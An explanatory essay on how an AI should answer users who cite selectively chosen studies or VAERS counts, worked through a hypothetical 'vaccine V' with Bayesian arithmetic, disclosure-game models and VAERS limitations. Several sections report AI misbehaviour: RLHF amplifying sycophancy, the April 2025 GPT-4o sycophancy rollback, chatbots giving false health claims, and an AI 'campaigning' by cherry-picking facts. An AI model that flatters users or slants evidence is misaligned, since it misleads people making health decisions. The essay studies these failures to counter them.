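# How AI should engage users who bring selectively chosen peer-reviewed evidence

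## Selective evidence and the three ways an AI can answer it

People who ask an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude health questions sometimes paste in the abstract of a published study, or a count of side effects from a government database, and ask whether it supports their view. The evidence can be genuine and still mislead, because somebody chose it for the side it supports and left out the rest. How a model should reply is partly a question of statistics and partly one of psychology and medical ethics, since the person asking usually has a decision to make and the right to make it.

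In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is deciding whether to have a new shot, "vaccine V". She pastes two peer-reviewed papers that link V to stroke, along with a count of 300 reported deaths within a week of the injection. She writes that V plainly causes strokes and that she plans to skip it, and she asks whether the model agrees. The papers and the count are real, but the research on V as a whole, most of which she has not seen, shows no added risk of stroke.

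A correcting answer would tell her that V does not cause strokes, that researchers looked for a rise in larger studies and found none, and that a death after a shot was not necessarily caused by it. A contextualizing answer would acknowledge that both papers report a link and that the 300 reports exist, then explain what the other studies found and what a bare count leaves out, and conclude that the evidence taken together points away from a stroke risk. A deferring answer would tell her that she has clearly looked into this, that the papers raise a fair concern, and that the choice is hers.

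### Telling the responses apart

An AI corrects a user when it says their conclusion is wrong and explains why. It contextualizes when it accepts the cited finding as real, supplies the evidence needed to weigh it, and says what the evidence as a whole suggests. It defers when it accepts the user's conclusion, or declines to assess it, because the user has cited evidence or has the right to decide.

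A model can use the same facts to correct the user or to contextualize her evidence. When it corrects her, it judges her conclusion, whereas when it contextualizes, it judges the evidence and lets her draw the conclusion herself, which is easy if the answer is clear. The definition of contextualizing includes a closing statement about the evidence as a whole because an answer without one can mislead. If a model only listed two studies for a link and two against, she would think that researchers are evenly split.

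The two grounds for deferring are not equally good. One peer-reviewed paper does not settle a question that dozens of other papers also address. She does have the right to decide what goes into her arm, but whether V causes strokes is a question of fact, not a choice. A model can tell her where the evidence points and still leave the decision about her arm to her. Under these definitions that is contextualizing, and it respects her decision as fully as deference would.

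Refusal can look like deference from the outside because both leave the user's conclusion unchallenged. When a user cites selected studies to support a claim about vaccines, a refusing model won't discuss vaccines at all and sends her to her doctor, whatever she has cited, while a deferring model discusses them but gives in to her claim. Flattery is about the user rather than her claim, so praise for her diligence can accompany any answer, including a correction. It becomes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, when trying to please her changes the content of the answer.

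Campaigning is harder to spot, because it can pass for correction. A model campaigns when it chooses facts to persuade a user to get vaccinated, mentioning the reassuring trials and leaving out a real but rare side effect. It is then using evidence selectively, as the user did. One fair test is whether different research findings would have changed the reply, as they would if the model were correcting the user.

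### What makes evidence selective

Selective evidence consists of true findings that the user, or whoever supplied them, chose according to which side they support. A person who happened to read two papers on V, without choosing them on any principle, has thin evidence but not selective evidence. Whether evidence is selective depends on how it was chosen, not on any single paper. An unrepresentative study is a real study whose result differs from what the whole body of relevant research shows. Selective evidence usually contains such studies, but it doesn't have to. If nearly every study favours a drug, someone who looks only for favourable papers will still reach the right conclusion, even though their evidence is selective.

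People can select evidence at different levels. The familiar way is to choose among studies, as with the woman's two papers. Another is to choose within one study, by quoting the one age group or outcome that went badly out of twenty that the researchers examined. A third is to give a number without its comparison, as with her count of 300 deaths. The count is accurate, but it comes without the number of people who had the shot or the number who would have died that week anyway.

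Some other problems look much like selective evidence in a chat window but need different handling. A fabricated citation refers to a paper that does not exist or that has different contents. AI models have invented many of these, and looking up the paper exposes them. A misread study is sound, but the user has misunderstood it. For example, she might take a finding of more strokes among people with a certain heart condition to apply to everyone. Reading the paper settles that. Selective evidence passes both checks because the papers exist and report what the user thinks they report, so a model that only verifies citations will miss the problem.

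Honest reliance on a minority finding is the case most easily mistaken for selective use of evidence. Suppose a user knows about the larger studies but relies on two others because only those two enrolled people over 65, her own age group. She chose them for their relevance to her, and might have chosen them even if their findings had been reassuring. Her reason may be a poor one, but it concerns method, so the model has to address whether the age difference justifies setting the larger studies aside, rather than send her a list of studies she has already considered.

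### Who does the selecting

A search engine can select the evidence without the user realizing it. A scoping review, *Parental Online Information Access and Childhood Vaccination Decisions in North America*, describes an older study in which a researcher named Kata searched Google for neutral terms such as "vaccine" and "vaccination". Among the first ten results, 24% were antivaccine on the American version and 13% on the Canadian one, so two people with the same neutral question could get different samples depending on which country they searched from. A pointed query such as "vaccine V stroke" probably skews the results more, since people who write pages on that pairing tend to suspect a connection.

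An advocate selects evidence on purpose. The owner of a website can list forty real papers that all support one conclusion, and a reader who copies two of them cannot see which papers the owner left out.

The AI may be the source of the selection. If the woman asked a chatbot last week for studies linking V to stroke, the papers she pastes today may be the ones it found. She might not have been very skeptical of them. McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help* (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a supposed health assistant a question and got incorrect information. The false claims included that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got a more conversational version found the information more credible. The experiment tested false claims, not slanted selections of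 true ones, but people are probably no warier of real studies from the same source.

Social media feeds select by what draws attention, and the best evidence on what this can do comes from a study of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout of early 2021, published in *Science* in 2024 by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They reasoned that content changes behaviour at scale only if it is both persuasive and widely seen, so they measured the two separately. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they ran randomized experiments in which thousands of survey participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and stated whether they intended to get vaccinated. The one attribute that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health, whether or not the headline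 was true. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing tools to predict the persuasive effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout, and weighted each link by its views.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they drew only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Vaccine-sceptical stories that nobody had flagged drew hundreds of millions. According to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, unflagged sceptical content therefore lowered the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per US Facebook user, against 0.05 points for flagged content, a 46-fold difference. The most-viewed link, with 54.9 million views, was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a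 healthy doctor who died two weeks after his shot. It drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. The death was real, and anyone who read the full article would learn that the cause was uncertain, but most people scrolling past probably read only the headline.

The figure of 46 is based on stated intentions rather than actual vaccinations. Survey participants reported their intentions after reading headlines, and the researchers projected those responses onto thousands of links that no participant had seen. "Unflagged vaccine-sceptical content" also covers more than selective evidence. Still, the gap is so large that its direction would hold even if the estimate were considerably wrong. The exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content is much less reliable. Tens of millions of people saw a true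 story about one death, while no story about everyone who had the shot and was fine reached as many people. The same mechanism applies to vaccine V.

### What peer review checks

The woman's two papers have passed peer review, unlike a headline on Facebook. Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor usually sends it to two or three specialists, who judge whether the methods could answer the question and whether the results support the conclusions. They often demand changes. They usually work from the manuscript alone, seldom see the raw data, rarely rerun the analysis and almost never repeat the study, so they can miss errors and deliberate fraud. They also don't require a result to match the rest of the literature, since a journal with that rule could never publish a surprising finding. Two papers that contradict each other can therefore both pass. Peer review is decent evidence that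 a paper is competent, but very weak evidence that its result is typical.

The same label also covers very different kinds of work:

- In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to the vaccine or to a comparison, so that apart from luck the groups differ only in what they received.
- In a cohort study, researchers follow people who did and did not get vaccinated in the ordinary course of life and compare how often each group falls ill, which leaves room for other differences between the groups to mislead.
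- In a case report, a doctor describes what happened to one patient or a handful, with no comparison group.
- In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question by rules they fixed beforehand, judge the quality of each and often pool the results.
- A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper whose findings it no longer considers reliable, because of serious error or misconduct.

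If one of the woman's papers reports three strokes in vaccinated patients, it may have passed peer review as a good case report, but it cannot show that vaccinated people have more strokes than others. A case report can still be useful because it may be the first sign of a harm that affects one person in 100,000, which a trial with a few thousand participants is too small to detect. Retraction can also come very late. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper on twelve children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. The journal did not retract it until 2010, so for twelve years anyone could cite it as peer-reviewed research in good standing.

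### Why a model might go along with her

A model may have all this information and still agree with her, partly because of how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting those preferences, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

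Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. For light training, their result comes down to

change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

where A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, r is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes, and the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given beforehand. In words, training makes the model agree more whenever the agreeing answers already in its repertoire score higher on average than the correcting ones. If it would practically never have agreed in the first place, there is next to nothing to amplify.

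To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed something false, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, where the reward favoured correction. They suggest that some raters may favour whatever feels supportive, and others may share the user's mistake.

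Their users offered a bare guess or objection, with no studies attached, so extending the findings to vaccine V is an inference. The vaccine case may well be harder, because a training penalty on agreement requires a way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues note that selective framing makes neutrality hard to distinguish from soft endorsement. A reply that only discussed the woman's two papers, and did so accurately, would be hard to classify as either.

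This effect appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

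### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Their report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, including learning about treatments (22%) and working out what is causing symptoms (25%). Of these users, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. Adults 65 and over, the woman's age group, are the least likely to use chatbots for health (17%), but that may be changing. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users.

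People who often use chatbots for health information are also more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. In May 2026, the health policy research organisation KFF polled 2,480 adults. Its report, *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse Vaccine Myths* (2026), found that 35% of those who use chatbots this way at least weekly thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, against 20% of those who never do. The differences held after KFF controlled for age, education, partisanship and other factors. The poll cannot show whether chatbot use led to these beliefs, and people who already distrust doctors may turn to chatbots more. For each of the four myths in the poll, at least half of the public answered only "probably true" or "probably false", which suggests that many people who arrive with a worrying study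 have not made up their minds.

KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year followed up with a doctor or other provider. But in a survey by the nonprofit West Health, 14% of recent users had skipped a provider they would otherwise have seen because of what an AI told them, which projects to roughly 14 million Americans.

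## What a chosen set of true studies can show

How much the woman's two papers should worry her about vaccine V depends on both what they report and how she got them. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the same two papers can raise the probability that V causes strokes from 1% to 80%, or barely change it.

### Total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on a logic of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. A reader can use such a logic to work out what two papers imply on their own, but not to decide whether to stop at two. Carnap therefore added a rule for applying it, the requirement of total evidence, which is to use all the relevant evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, which traces the rule to a 1950 book, takes "available" to mean available to the scientist or to her scientific community. The difference matters here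 because the woman has two papers and medical researchers have many more. An AI that can look up the rest is closer to the community's position than to hers.

The word "support" can also mislead. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes incremental support, where evidence makes a hypothesis more probable than it was before, from overall support, the hypothesis's probability given the total evidence. The woman's papers may well give incremental support to the idea that V causes strokes while its overall support stays tiny. An AI would therefore be wrong to tell her that the papers count for nothing or to agree that they settle the matter.

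A reader's total evidence includes what she knows about how the papers reached her. Suppose a friend takes two marbles from a jar without looking, and both are red. That is a decent reason to think much of the jar is red. If the friend had instead tipped the jar out and searched for two red marbles, they would show only that the jar held at least two red ones.

### Forty studies of vaccine V

Suppose researchers have run 40 independent studies of V and stroke. If V has no effect, each study has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a statistically significant rise in strokes due to luck. (Researchers commonly accept a 5% error rate, and half of those errors point towards harm.) If V does cause strokes, each study has a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

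The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if V causes strokes divided by the probability of seeing it if V doesn't. If someone picks a study without knowing its result and it turns out to be alarming, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.025, or 20 to 1 in favour of harm. If they pick two this way and both are alarming, it is 20 × 20, or 400 to 1.

Now suppose that the woman went through all 40 looking for alarms and pasted two of them, and that the AI has seen none of the others. All it has learned is that there were at least two alarms to find. If V causes strokes, that was practically certain, because about 20 of the 40 studies would have raised one. If V is harmless, the probability is one minus the chance of no false alarms and the chance of exactly one:

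1 − 0.975^40 − 40 × 0.025 × 0.975^39 ≈ 0.264

Dividing 1 by 0.264 gives about 3.8 to 1, so the same papers now provide evidence about a hundredth as strong as before.

If the AI then looks up the other 38 studies and none of them found a rise, the evidence favours V being harmless. A study is more likely to find no rise if V is harmless (97.5%) than if it causes strokes (50%), so each such study divides the ratio by 1.95. Together, the 38 studies change the ratio from 400 to 1 in favour of harm to roughly 260 million to 1 against it.

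To turn a ratio into a probability, the reader needs a starting probability. If she gave a 1% probability that V causes strokes before seeing any study, her starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 400 gives odds of 400 to 99, or a probability of about 80%. Multiplying by 3.8 instead gives about 3.7%. Papers found by searching are even weaker evidence when the literature is larger. With 100 studies, a harmless vaccine would produce two or more false alarms 72% of the time, so finding two is almost no evidence that V causes strokes.

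| How the two alarming studies reached the reader | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drew them blindly | 400 to 1 for harm | 80% |
| Someone searched 40 studies for alarms, the rest unseen | 3.8 to 1 for harm | 3.7% |
| Someone searched 100 studies for alarms, the rest unseen | 1.4 to 1 for harm | 1.4% |
| The other 38 of 40 found no rise | 260 million to 1 against harm | about 1 in 26 billion |

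The figure of 3.8 assumes that the woman would have pasted two alarms however many she found. If she would have pasted every one, then there were only two, the other 38 studies found nothing, and her message is overwhelming evidence that V is safe. So it matters a lot whether she means "here are two examples" or "these are the only ones I could find".

The AI doesn't need all 38 of the other studies. Nine that found no rise are enough to cancel out two alarms, even if she drew those two at random, because 1.95 to the ninth power is about 408. This works only if the AI didn't choose the nine for being reassuring.

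### Shared flaws and missing studies

The figure of 260 million is not credible, because it comes from multiplying 40 results as if they were independent, and real studies seldom are. For example, the woman's two papers might both draw on the same hospital records. The second would then add almost nothing to the first, and even a blind draw would give something close to 20 to 1, which raises a starting probability of 1% to 17%.

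A flaw shared by all 40 studies does more damage. People who are already very ill often put off a vaccination, so the vaccinated group may start out healthier, which can hide a real harm. Suppose such a flaw cut every study's chance of detecting strokes from 50% to 5% and left the false-alarm rate unchanged. Then we should expect about 38 studies to find no rise whether or not V was dangerous, and two alarms among 40 would favour harm slightly, by 1.5 to 1.

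Even if the reader gives a flaw like this only a 1% chance, the evidence against harm shrinks from 260 million to 1 to about 67 to 1. A few studies with a different design can strengthen it much more than additional studies with the same design, which add little. Sixty-seven to 1 is still strong evidence. If she initially thought harm had a 1% probability, it lowers that to about 1 in 6,600.

Publication bias is the tendency of journals and researchers to publish some results more readily than others. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) note that scientists regularly fail to publish negative or null results, a pattern known as the file-drawer effect. If a study that finds no rise is half as likely to be published as an alarming one, false alarms make up 4.9% of the published studies of a harmless vaccine instead of 2.5%. For a woman who searched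 40 published studies, the ratio drops from 3.8 to about 1.7.

Publication bias can also hide evidence that a drug is harmful, because its manufacturer has reason not to publish alarming results. If alarming studies were published at only a tenth of the rate of reassuring ones, two alarming studies among 40 published papers would favour harm by about 37 to 1. A user who suspects V's manufacturer of this is making a serious argument. Rebutting it would take evidence that the studies were registered in advance or run by people with no stake in V, not just a count of published studies.

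Researchers can also select within a single study. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes a model of clinical trials in which a researcher can manipulate who enrols, who gets the treatment and which results are reported. If the team behind one of the woman's papers checked 20 independent outcomes and reported whichever looked worst, its chance of a false alarm was about 40%, rather than the 2.5% for a single outcome, so an alarm from that team is very weak evidence.

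### When silence is evidence

Because the woman pasted two alarming papers and no reassuring ones, an AI might suspect that she is withholding the reassuring ones. Economists have a well-known argument of this kind.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who may report or withhold any of several facts about his product but can't lie. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can detect withholding, she will assume the worst about anything he withholds, so his best response is to disclose everything that bears on her decision. He credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in 1980.

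Suppose a furnace has a test score from 1 to 10, every score is equally common, and only the seller knows the score. If buyers took silence to mean an average furnace, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show the score. Buyers would then take silence to mean a score from 1 to 5, which averages 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. The reasoning repeats until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the score.

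The result depends on the buyer knowing that a score exists. If half of all sellers never had their furnace tested, a silent seller may have nothing to hide. By the same reasoning as before, sellers with scores of 1 to 4 can now stay silent and pass as untested, and a silent seller's furnace is worth about 4.6 on average instead of 1. Milgrom mentions this case, in which the buyer can't verify how much the seller knows, but doesn't explore it.

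The other premises are that the seller wants the sale whatever the truth is, that disclosure costs him nothing, and that the buyer thinks all of this through. Hardly any of this fits the woman with her two papers. She has probably pasted everything she has. She isn't selling anything, and she is the one harmed if she is wrong about V. An AI that took her silence for concealment would usually be mistaken. It is more reasonable to infer concealment by whoever supplied the papers, such as the owner of a site about V's dangers, who has probably come across the larger studies and left them out.

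Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts, which is closer to a conversation with an AI. The salesman shows the most favourable facts, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A sender saw noisy clues about a hidden value and could disclose at most one or three of them, depending on the rules. The sender saw 50 clues, 10, or only as many as they could disclose. A receiver then guessed the value, and the sender earned more the higher the guess.

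As the theory predicts, the senders mostly picked better-looking clues when they had more to choose from. A minority refused to show high clues when they knew the true value was low. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not by enough, and their guesses were too high in every version. In theory, if the pool keeps growing while the number of disclosed clues stays fixed, the disclosed clues end up carrying no information. Farina and colleagues told receivers the size of the pool, but acknowledge that people outside the laboratory often don't know it.

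Many people ignore unseen evidence even when they know how it was left out. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them mostly numbers on the side they had guessed. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting, so they could roughly infer the missing numbers. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers on the screen.

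Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that many of these people never thought of the hidden numbers. Neglect increased when the arithmetic was harder, even though working out the missing numbers was not. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see reduced neglect by about half. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong neglect of selection, in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes. A vaccine decision is more emotional than a task with numbers, so the reminder may work less well there. Still, if the woman is like Enke's participants, she may never have thought about the other studies of V, rather than having rejected them.

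### Persuasion with nothing hidden

A person who chooses what to investigate can influence a decision even if they disclose everything they find. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he chooses how to investigate.

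Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then convicts all 60, half of whom are guilty, even though she knows exactly how and why he designed the investigation.

The judge has reasoned correctly about probability. She is certain that 40 defendants are innocent and thinks each of the other 60 has an even chance of being guilty, which averages out to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor benefits because she convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%, so he brings as many cases as possible to exactly that level. A person deciding whether to have a shot also faces a yes-or-no choice. An advocate who wants her to skip V only has to make her worried enough to skip it, even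 if she isn't convinced that it causes strokes.

The prosecutor is unusual because he commits to a design in advance and can't hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that medical research comes close, because major journals require researchers to register a randomized trial before they enrol anyone. They also mention tobacco companies, which commissioned outside studies of smoking and could limit how precise those studies were. Registration helps with the problem of unpublished results, but the sponsor still chooses the question. If V's manufacturer ran only trials too small to detect a rise in strokes and published every one, a reader could see all the results and still learn little about strokes.

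### A propagandist who reports only true results

In 1954, the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet emphasizing research favourable to smoking. Some of the research the industry promoted came from independent scientists. Weatherall and colleagues started from this case and built a computer simulation to find out whether promoting favourable research could work without any fraud.

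In the simulation, a group of scientists compares two treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but nobody knows that at the start. In each round, the scientists try whichever treatment they favour on a number of cases, share the results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out doubtful about B, run no experiments and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to make B look worse.

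Across a wide range of settings, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse, even though every result the policy makers received was real. In one of the main settings, B works 55% of the time and each experiment has ten cases, so B succeeds less than half the time in about a quarter of the experiments. With 20 scientists all testing B, the propagandist has around five such results to pass on every round. If each experiment had 1,000 cases, fewer than one experiment in a thousand would come out this way, and he would have almost no such results to pass on.

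Policy makers did better when they listened to more of the scientists and when B's advantage was larger. But they often did worse when the scientific community was larger and each of them still listened to the same number of scientists, because the extra scientists produced more misleading results for the propagandist to share. The same thing happens with vaccine V when the literature grows from 40 studies to 100. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war in which, each round, the scientists' results pull a policy maker's belief towards the truth and the propagandist's pull it away. When the propagandist's pull is stronger, a long scientific debate gives him more time to mislead policy makers.

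They also let the propagandist run his own experiments and publish only the ones that suited him. He did best by making them as small as possible. If he had 1,000 cases to test, one large experiment would very probably favour B and leave him nothing to publish, but 1,000 experiments of one case each would give him hundreds of real failures. Sharing other people's results was still often more effective, and it costs much less.

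In another version, a journalist replaced the propagandist and tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had shared everything, and often more slowly than if he had picked two results at random. The balance never made their beliefs more accurate than they would otherwise have been. An AI that answered the woman's two papers with only two reassuring ones would be doing what this journalist did.

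The policy makers in the simulation are rational only in a limited sense, because they treat results from the propagandist the same as results from scientists and may count an experiment twice if it reaches them from both. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. More importantly, the policy makers never consider why this source keeps sending failures of B, so in Carnap's terms they are not using their total evidence. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might protect themselves by adjusting for filtered evidence, and leave the method to future work. The drop from 400 to 3.8 is an adjustment of that kind, but it was possible only because the example specified the size of the pool and the method of search. Real readers rarely know either, and a chatbot that picked true facts to please its user would be harder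 to adjust for than a tobacco company.

### What the AI needs to find out

For vaccine V, an AI needs to know how many studies exist, how the woman's two were found and what the others found. The other results matter most, because once the AI has them all, how she found hers makes no difference. The 38 studies that found no rise outweigh the two that did by the same amount whether she picked those two blindly or went looking for them. A systematic review is the natural place to find all the results. If the AI runs its own search instead, a leading query can skew its results just as it can skew hers.

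When the AI can't see the other results, it has to judge how much the woman's papers show from the size of the literature and how she found them, which it can ask her. If a doctor gave her the two most recent papers, they are less likely to be skewed toward her worry than if she found them by typing that worry into a search engine.

If she doesn't remember, the AI should not average 400 and 3.8, because the fact that she has two alarms suggests that somebody went looking for them. If V were harmless, a blind draw of two studies would produce two false alarms only once in 1,600 tries, while a search of 40 studies would turn up two about a quarter of the time. If the AI begins by thinking a blind draw and a search equally likely, the ratio is about 4.7 to 1. Even if it begins 90% confident that she drew blindly, the ratio is only about 12 to 1, which raises a 1% probability of harm to 11%.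 The AI can then tell her that the two papers are a reason to look further, but that she can't determine whether V causes strokes without the other studies.

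## What reports of side effects can and cannot show

The woman's count of 300 deaths is a total of reports people sent in about deaths that followed a shot of V. It is a different kind of evidence from her two papers because it didn't come from a designed study. In the United States, such reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the country's drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), have run together since 1990.

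VAERS exists because clinical trials are too small to find rare harms. *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* (Morris, 2025) gives the example of a condition that normally affects 1 person in 10,000. A trial with 20,000 people in each group could reliably detect a rise only if the vaccine made the condition about seven times as common. Detecting a doubling would take more than 250,000 people per group. Regulators therefore approve vaccines knowing that rare side effects may turn up later.

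### How a report gets into VAERS

Anyone can file a VAERS report, including patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers. The form asks which vaccine the person had and when, what happened afterwards, and what other illnesses and medicines might matter. US law requires doctors to report certain events, and manufacturers to report any they learn of, even if they don't suspect the vaccine caused them. A trained coder then assigns standard medical terms to each report, as *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* describes. For a death, a hospital stay or another serious outcome, VAERS staff try to get the medical records. The public can download the reports with the names removed.

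No one ever has to show that a vaccine caused the event described in a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). In the early 2000s, an anaesthesiologist named James Laidler reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Hulk. According to FactCheck.org's article *What VAERS Can and Can't Do*, the report went into the database, and staff deleted it only after contacting him and getting his agreement. Obvious hoaxes make up less than 1% of reports, and honest reports of coincidences are a much more common problem. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that most reported events are found, when investigated, not to be associated with vaccination.

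Britain's medicines regulator runs a similar system, the Yellow Card scheme, and the European Medicines Agency runs EudraVigilance. Both collect reports of suspected side effects from drugs as well as vaccines, and a bare count from either has much the same weaknesses as a count from VAERS.

### What a count leaves out

To work out how risky V is, a reader needs to know how many people received V. VAERS usually doesn't contain that number. (COVID-19 vaccines were an exception during the public health emergency, when CDC received reliable counts of doses.) FactCheck.org describes how an anti-vaccination group once searched VAERS for the vaccine batches with the most reports and publicized them as "hot lots". Batches vary in size, so one with 100,000 doses will normally have more reports than one with 3,000.

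VAERS also has no comparison group, because everyone in it has had a vaccine. Some 70-year-olds have strokes every week, and some of those strokes will follow a vaccination by chance. Without data on unvaccinated 70-year-olds, VAERS can't show how many strokes to expect anyway. Because people can file a report without establishing a cause, the database mixes true side effects with coincidences, and individual reports usually contain too little detail to tell them apart.

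The number of reports can also exceed the number of events. Since May 2025, the public files have included follow-up reports about the same person, vaccine and dose, not just the first report. According to the VAERS guide, these added reports don't represent additional events. If the woman's source counted rows in the new files, her 300 reports could describe fewer than 300 deaths.

### Missing reports and extra reports

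VAERS receives reports of only some of the events that follow vaccination, and the share varies widely. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) compared VAERS reporting rates with rates from medical records. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, and between 12% and 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. A much smaller share of mild events is reported. A 1995 estimate cited by FactCheck.org put the share below 1% for rashes after the MMR vaccine.

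People who think the official numbers hide a disaster often multiply every count by 100. They rely on a statement in a 2010 Harvard Pilgrim Health Care report that fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported. Michael Klompas, one of its authors, told FactCheck.org that the figure includes mild, expected effects such as sore arms, which people rarely report. Multiplying the woman's count by 100 would give 30,000 deaths in a week. If 10 million people had the shot and 2% of people like them die each year, that would be about eight times the usual weekly number, which would be hard to miss in ordinary death records.

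Publicity increases the share of cases that get reported. VAERS captured 13% of anaphylaxis cases after ordinary flu vaccine but 76% after the vaccine for the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Morris cites a finding that nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990 came in 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were new and constantly in the news. Reports of sunburn, toothache and abnormal dreams also rose sharply that year. A sudden rise in reports after a new vaccine can therefore result from the number of doses and the attention, even if the risk per dose hasn't changed.

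Timing can mislead in the same way. In an older analysis that Morris cites, 45% of reported events happened on the day of the shot, another 20% the next day, and 92.5% within two weeks. People are more likely to connect an illness with a shot they had yesterday than with one they had in the spring, so reports of almost any illness cluster in the first few days after a shot. The 300 deaths the woman cites all fell within a week of the injection, but that is weak evidence that V caused them.

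### Looking for unusual patterns

Without a denominator, researchers can still ask whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a vaccine's reports. This is called disproportionality analysis. It starts by sorting reports into four groups:

- a: reports of the event after the vaccine of interest
- b: reports of anything else after that vaccine
- c: reports of the event after other vaccines
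- d: reports of anything else after other vaccines

Two measures are common, and *Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products* gives formulas for both. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares of reports, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Suppose VAERS holds 20,000 reports for V, including 400 of stroke, and 400,000 reports for other vaccines, including 2,000 of stroke. Stroke accounts for 2% of V's reports and 0.5% of the others, so the PRR is 4. The ROR is (400 / 19,600) / (2,000 / 398,000), or about 4.06. The two ratios are close because stroke makes up a small share of the reports in both groups.

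According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, analysts commonly flag a drug-event pair if it has a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, of at least 4. Another common rule requires at least three or five reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. V easily passes, with a chi-square of around 750 and an interval for its ROR from about 3.6 to 4.5.

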